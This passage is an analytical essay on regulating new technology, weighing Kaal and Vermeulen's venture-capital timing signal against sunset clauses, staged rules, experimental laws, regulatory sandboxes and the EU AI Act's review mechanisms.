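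Kaal cites Stuart Banner's history of securities law to support his account of crises, but it fits poorly with his account of technology. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner looked for bursts of regulation after improvements in the speed of information. He found none that he could plausibly trace to faster stagecoaches and ships, the telegraph or the telephone, although traders eagerly adopted each of them. New rules mostly followed crashes, though he calls this a general trend, not an absolute rule. The old rules may have suited telegraph trading well enough, or legislators may have missed a need for new ones until prices fell. The second explanation would support Kaal's claim that rules lag behind technology, but it would also mean that showing legislators a new technology is not enough to make them act.

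Other critics deny that slowness is the law's main fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and soon proves brittle. It proposes relying instead on the general law that courts already apply. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield argues that law is often far ahead of technology. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI at the federal level alone. AI is therefore already subject to some rules, though the count does not measure how well they work.

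Some delay is also useful. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* explains that a technology's risks emerge only once it has reached a good part of its market, and that regulators would waste a great deal of effort writing rules for every invention that later failed. Regulators therefore need to decide when to start work on a particular technology, and Kaal's proposal is most interesting as a way to make that decision.

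### What 77,000 venture capital deals are supposed to show

Kaal and Vermeulen set out the proposal in *How to regulate disruptive innovation* (2017), a peer-reviewed article in the law and technology journal *Jurimetrics*. They used data on over 77,000 venture capital deals made with more than 35,000 US companies between 2005 and 2015. The companies averaged a little over two deals each, so the data can show companies moving from their first funding to later rounds.

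Kaal uses the amount of investment a technology receives over time, and the stage at which it receives it, as a proxy for the need to regulate. Venture capitalists study young companies closely before investing, so their deals reflect what they have learned. Kaal calls this kind of information decentralised. Regulators can buy it from commercial databases such as CB Insights or PitchBook without waiting for a company to fail or break the law.

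Regulators would use rising investment to identify technologies to examine, and low investment to identify those not worth their time. The kinds of company that attract money would also help them define the technology. *Regulation Tomorrow* argues more generally that data should drive decisions about what, when and how to regulate. Its three co-authors worry about excessive caution as well as harm. They think a regulator without enough facts tends to do nothing, which favours the status quo and can keep useful products off the market.

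Venture capital is a sensible place to look for new technology. *Adventure Capital* (2024) cites research by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, who found that among US public companies founded since 1968, those that once had venture backing account for 77% of total market value and 92% of research and development spending.

Kaal and Vermeulen illustrate their idea but do not test it. A test would compare the year in which each technology's investment signal appeared with the year in which injuries, disputes or gaps in the law became visible. It would have to include technologies that attracted a lot of money but never needed a new rule. Kaal writes that investment data allow "accurate predictions" of the next big thing, but a description of past deals cannot establish that.

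### The timing signal

Early-stage investment pays for companies that are still developing a product, and later-stage investment pays for expansion. In the most specific part of their proposal, Kaal and Vermeulen suggest that regulators should pay attention to a technology when early-stage investment in it peaks and later-stage investment starts to rise quickly. By then, investors have made most of their first investments, and the surviving companies are about to reach many more customers.

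An invented technology shows how the signal would look, with investment in millions of dollars:

| Year | Early-stage investment | Later-stage investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 12 |
| 4 | 68 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |

Early-stage investment peaks in year 3. At the end of year 4, a regulator sees a fall from 70 to 68, which could mean that investment has peaked or only paused. The pattern is clear only at the end of year 5, and by then later-stage investment is five times what it was in year 3. If the regulator then starts a rulemaking that takes five years, the rule is ready at the end of year 10. The signal comes earlier than a scandal would, but it does not speed up the slow procedure in the second step of Kaal's argument. It would be more useful for starting a quicker response, such as an inquiry or a request for information from the companies.

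Early-stage investment can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the technology. A recession or higher interest rates can produce a peak in every sector at once. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when certain kinds of company became cheaper to start, investors began to give small sums to many more of them, expecting to abandon more of them too. Cloud computing lowered these costs during the years Kaal and Vermeulen studied, so some of the growth in early deals in their data may reflect the lower cost of starting companies rather than greater confidence in the products.

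The same change shifted the share of venture capital towards ideas whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies with expensive first experiments. A regulator who relied on venture capital data would see a lot of new software and might overlook a technology that is slow and expensive to develop but more dangerous when it fails.

### Expected profit and harm to other people

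Investors look for profit, and the most profitable technologies need not be the most harmful. A popular and harmless app may attract more money than a laboratory technique that could kill people. Investors do care about harms that lead to lawsuits or bans, because these cost companies money, but they have much less reason to care about damage the company will never have to pay for.

Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, distinguish between risky and uncertain technologies. With a risky technology, the kind of harm is obvious and only its likelihood is unknown, as with crashes of self-driving cars. With an uncertain technology, nobody can list the possible harms in advance, and their example is 3D printing. Deal data showing growing investment in self-driving cars could at least prompt a regulator to start collecting accident figures. A chart of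 investment in 3D printer makers would not have shown that people would use the machines to make guns. Kaal's data therefore help least with unforeseeable developments, on which his argument depends heavily.

Kołacz and colleagues prefer to leave risky technologies to the courts at first, because litigants bring judges information about harm free of charge. This information arrives only after someone has been hurt, but it describes the harm directly, so it complements investment data well.

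Kaal and his co-authors also want regulation to be "demand-driven", which gives weight to what consumers want from new products but leaves out people who are affected by a product without buying it. Demand figures for a ride service include the passenger who gets a cheap ride, but not the taxi driver who loses income or the neighbour who puts up with the traffic. An essay published by the British think tank Policy Network argues that investors' willingness to fund disruptive digital companies through years of large losses is having a powerful effect on working conditions. Deal data could alert a regulator that investors are subsidising such a company on a large scale, but someone would still have to ask drivers how it affects them.

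### AI spending that the deals leave out

Kaal and his co-authors used AI as one of their examples in 2017, with charts that showed venture investment in AI companies growing steeply. They were right about the direction five years before the release of ChatGPT, but the White House had already published a report in October 2016 on how government should prepare for AI. Regulators also needed details that the investment totals did not show, such as which uses of AI would spread first and whom they might hurt.

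The charts also could not show work that large companies paid for themselves. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. Google funded that research from its budget, so there was no venture capital deal to record. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations.

Venture deal data include big companies' purchases of stakes in start-ups but not their internal spending, which is now far larger. Fan (2018) reports that in 2015 corporate venture arms put about $7.7 billion into 930 funding rounds, 21% of all deals. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending for 2026. AI data centres are a major reason for this spending, though not all of it is for AI.

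Several of these companies had venture backing when they were young, so they help explain the large share of research spending that Gornall and Strebulaev found. They no longer need venture capitalists to finance a new product, and a regulator who watches only start-up funding will miss what they build. Their financial reports could fill part of the gap, since public companies disclose capital spending every quarter. But the total spent on data centres does not show what the AI systems running in them will be used for.

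## Sunset clauses, experimental laws and sandboxes, and their use for AI

Venture capital data may show a regulator when to look at a technology, but the regulator still has to write a rule before anyone knows much about the product. Several older legal tools make it easier to correct a rule that turns out badly:

- A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.
- Experimental legislation applies a rule for a limited time, place or group, so that officials can evaluate it before extending it.
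- A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes or adapts some of the usual rules.
- Principles-based rules state an aim, such as treating customers fairly, and leave firms to choose the means.

Öko-Institut's *Regulatory Experiments Guide for Public Administrations* distinguishes sandboxes from experimental laws by what officials want to learn about. In a sandbox, they test an innovation, such as self-driving delivery vehicles that a city exempts from a traffic rule. With an experimental law, they test the rule itself, for example by trying out a new traffic rule in one district. People often confuse the two, and in practice a single trial can do both.

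### Which of these tools are Kaal's

Kaal invented none of the four. In his 2013 essay, he lists eight proposals for reducing the harm from regulatory cycles and credits mandatory sunsets to Roberta Romano of Yale. Of these, he cites his own work only for automatic triggers, where he also cites McDonnell. The tools he adopts in the essay were already in use, CoCos by banks and settlements by prosecutors.

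Kaal's later work on technology is partly a survey of existing proposals for the pacing problem. *Dynamic Regulation for Innovation* (Kaal 2016) evaluates them and separates the dynamic ones from the rest. His own remedy that year was to use investment data, though *Regulation Tomorrow* also recommends principles-based rules and sandboxes, which others had developed.

Kaal adds that such tools should be judged by whether they bring regulators new information and help them adapt. A sunset clause does only part of this, because it sets a date for a decision but someone must still collect the facts.

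### The dispute over sunsets in finance

In *Regulating in the Dark*, Romano (2014) proposes that financial laws passed after a crisis lapse after about five or six years unless lawmakers review and renew them. By then, people should better understand what caused the crisis and what effects the law has had.

Romano agrees with Kaal that Congress legislates in a crisis with too little information, but she is less hopeful about what well-informed officials can achieve. Experts negotiated the Basel II bank capital rules from 1998 to 2004 without the pressure of a banking crisis at home. Yet she argues that the Basel rules encouraged banks around the world to hold mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, which helped turn an American mortgage crisis into a global one. Because nobody can reliably predict how firms will respond to each new rule, she wants lawmakers to plan on revising it.

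Congress can repeal a bad law, but normally only if the House, the Senate and the president agree. With a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the law need that agreement instead.

Romano's evidence that sunsets work comes from the American states. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures passed sunset laws to review their administrative agencies. Researchers at the time judged the reviews successful on balance. Legislatures closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took time and money. Romano admits that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. It also concerns agency reviews, which are a poor guide to what large banks would do if a major financial statute were about to expire.

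Coffee expects the banks to capture the review and get an outcome that harms the public. He also argues that the flaws in crisis laws tend to go away even without a sunset clause. In his 2013 list, Kaal writes that Coffee prefers the SEC's general power to grant exemptions, which lets the agency relax a rule without putting a whole statute at risk.

The dates of two American laws suggest that Coffee is right to worry. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, so under Romano's timetable it would have come up for renewal between July 2007 and July 2008, as the mortgage crisis was breaking. The Dodd-Frank Act would have come up between July 2015 and July 2016. Markets had recovered by then, and the Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, controlled both houses of Congress. President Obama could have vetoed a repeal, but he could not have stopped the act from expiring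 if Congress had not voted to renew it.

### Whitehead's staged rules

In *The Goldilocks Approach*, the Cornell law professor Charles Whitehead (2012) also warns that industry influence grows as a sunset date approaches. He would introduce a new rule in stages while the public is still paying attention. Regulators would start by publishing the rule's goals, the criteria for judging it and the procedure for changing it, which would make it harder for lobbyists to sway the review later. An expert panel could make its own assessment and publish a record of its deliberations.

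Whitehead is cautious mainly because people change their behaviour when the rules change. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety standards for cars had protected the occupants but encouraged drivers to be less careful, so more pedestrians died. Other researchers disputed the result, and some found no such effect from seatbelts. Whitehead thinks financial rules can shift risk in a similar way.

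He borrows the logic of staging from real options theory, which values a project partly by the chances it gives managers to change course. A mining company that buys land can explore it before deciding whether to dig. In an invented example applying this reasoning to regulation, an aggressive rule is worth 100 if it works and −120 if it backfires, and the regulator puts the chance of success at 60%. The rule's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12. A cautious rule is certain to be worth 20, so the regulator chooses it.

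The regulator could instead try the aggressive rule on a small part of the market first. Going slowly reduces the value of a successful rule from 100 to 90, and a failed trial causes a loss of 12 before the regulator withdraws the rule. The expected value rises to 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 12 = 49.2, well above that of the cautious rule. The advantage disappears only if the loss from a failed trial exceeds 85. Whitehead accepts this limit and says staging makes more sense when regulators can change course easily than when they would have to switch to a completely different scheme halfway through.

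His best example is TRACE, the American system for reporting trades in corporate bonds. Dealers feared that publishing prices would make bonds harder to trade, so NASD, their self-regulatory body, began by publishing prices for only 500 bonds in July 2002. It expanded the list to 4,600 in April 2003, to 17,000 in October 2004 and to nearly all of the roughly 29,000 bonds on the market soon afterwards. A committee advised on how the market was being affected, and NASD had the authority to set the pace. Researchers later found that trading costs fell and that bonds were generally no harder to buy or sell, although dealers became less willing to hold large stocks of them.

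TRACE worked the way Kaal wanted a dynamic rule to work, and it also specified which body had to decide. But the effects of publishing bond prices show up within months. A capital rule is supposed to prevent a banking crisis that may be decades away, so two years without a crisis would reveal little about whether the rule works.

Phasing in a rule is also not enough by itself. Regulators planned to phase in the Volcker Rule, and they asked the public more than 1,300 questions in their proposal. But Whitehead points out that the proposal did not expressly provide for changing the rule in response to what regulators learned during the phase-in.

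Whitehead concedes that staging shares several faults with sunsets. Both give lobbyists repeated opportunities and leave firms unsure what the final rule will be. A bank that expects tougher capital requirements may take more risk before they arrive. An assessment made soon after a crisis may also exaggerate the danger, a serious problem for anyone who, like Romano, thinks crisis laws are already hasty. Whitehead suggests a longer staging period, but that brings the review closer to the time when the public loses interest.

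### What experiments cost the people in them

Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who specialises in temporary and experimental laws, applies these tools to new technology. Ranchordás's post *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends sunset clauses for fast-changing products, because the law on them can easily become obsolete. It also proposes sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until a stated condition is met. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* gives the example of a rule on driverless cars that would take effect only once regulators know more about the cars or once the cars are widely on sale.

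Temporary rules make it harder for people to plan. If a ride service is legal only under a two-year trial, a driver who takes out a five-year loan to buy a car for it cannot know whether the work will still be legal when the last payment is due. Experiments also treat similar people differently. A taxi firm on one side of a district boundary may have to buy a licence that its competitor across the road does not need.

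Lawmakers can defend that inequality if the experiment teaches them something. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design often prevents this and causes legal as well as scientific problems. If a city relaxes its taxi rules in one district and complaints fall, the cause may be the new rules or good weather. To find out, the city would need a comparable district under the old rules. Choosing the districts by lottery would give the best evidence, but residents would then live under different laws by chance.

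### The British financial sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016. At first it admitted firms in groups, but since August 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time. Accepted firms can test a product on a limited number of customers, with guidance and sometimes a waiver of particular rules. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications for the first two groups.

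In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues examined whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. Groups of firms entered at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

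These are good results for the firms. The study did not measure whether customers lost money or received misleading information, so it cannot show that the sandbox protected them. It also did not measure whether the FCA improved any general rule because of what it learned from the sandbox, which matters most for Kaal's theory.

The funding result also complicates Kaal's proposal to use investment data. If a place in the sandbox attracts investors, the regulator's own approval may have caused part of the rise in investment it sees in a technology.

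### The EU's AI Act

*Adaptive Regulation* argues that broad principles do not make these tools unnecessary. Some lawyers disagree, because they think officials and courts can interpret general words to fit new products. The paper's example is the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended purpose, such as healthcare or law enforcement. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no single purpose, so legislators added separate obligations for them before adopting the act in 2024.

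The episode is good evidence that a detailed classification can become outdated before it becomes law. It is weaker evidence against broad principles, because the draft's categories were fairly specific. A general duty to take reasonable care would have covered a chatbot from the start, though developers might have had to wait for a court to decide what that involved.

The act contains both a sandbox scheme and scheduled reviews. As adopted in 2024, it required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The authority can stop a test if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk. National authorities must also report every year on incidents and lessons from the sandboxes and, where relevant,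 recommend changes to the act.

That last duty is a feedback effect in Kaal's sense, and it goes further than anything he specified for settlements. The information will still come mainly from companies that volunteer, and a company that suspects its system is dangerous has little reason to invite a regulator to watch the tests.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must consider every year whether to change the act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It can amend the high-risk list itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either of them opposes it, which reverses the default of a sunset clause. The arrangement avoids the danger in the Dodd-Frank example, where opponents could end a law by doing nothing. But it also lets the Commission complete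 every review on time and leave an outdated list unchanged.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the obligations for high-risk systems until it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. This resembles Ranchordás's sunrise clause with a deadline. However, the condition was based on how ready companies and standards bodies were, not on how much harm the systems were causing in the meantime.

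Other recent proposals differ on the purpose of adaptable rules. Georgetown Law (2025) calls for regulatory experiments in digital technology that preserve public accountability and allow precaution against problems such as insecure data and entrenched bias, whereas Kaal and his co-authors worried more about caution keeping useful products off the market. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) argues that regulation can stimulate innovation only where firms can realistically create or adopt alternatives. Otherwise, a rule that merely raises their costs is unlikely to make them more productive, and an expiry date would not change that while the rule is in force.

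### Kaal's reputation system for AI

After the release of ChatGPT, Kaal proposed in *AI Governance via Web3 Reputation System* that Web3 communities help govern AI, using reputation that members can earn and lose. Web3 is a loose name for online services built on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls.

Kaal and the mathematician Craig Calcaterra had already designed reputation systems of this kind. Members earn tokens for useful work and stake some of them when they vote on whether a contribution is sound. Members who vote with the majority gain tokens, and those in the minority lose their stake.

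The proposal keeps two ideas from dynamic regulation, decentralised information and constant feedback, but changes the regulator's role considerably. In 2013, Kaal wanted officials to receive the information and decide whether to write a fixed rule. In a reputation system, members' votes have consequences straight away, so nobody has to wait for an agency to act.

The votes reward agreement, even when the majority is wrong. Suppose ten reviewers each stake 10 tokens on whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe. Eight vote yes and two vote no. In a simple version of the system, the eight share the 20 forfeited tokens and gain 2.5 each. If the advice later harms patients, the two who voted no have already lost their tokens. Next time, they have a reason to vote the way they expect the others to.

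The community also has no power over a company that stays outside it. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre can ignore a bad score unless its customers care about the score or a law requires a response.
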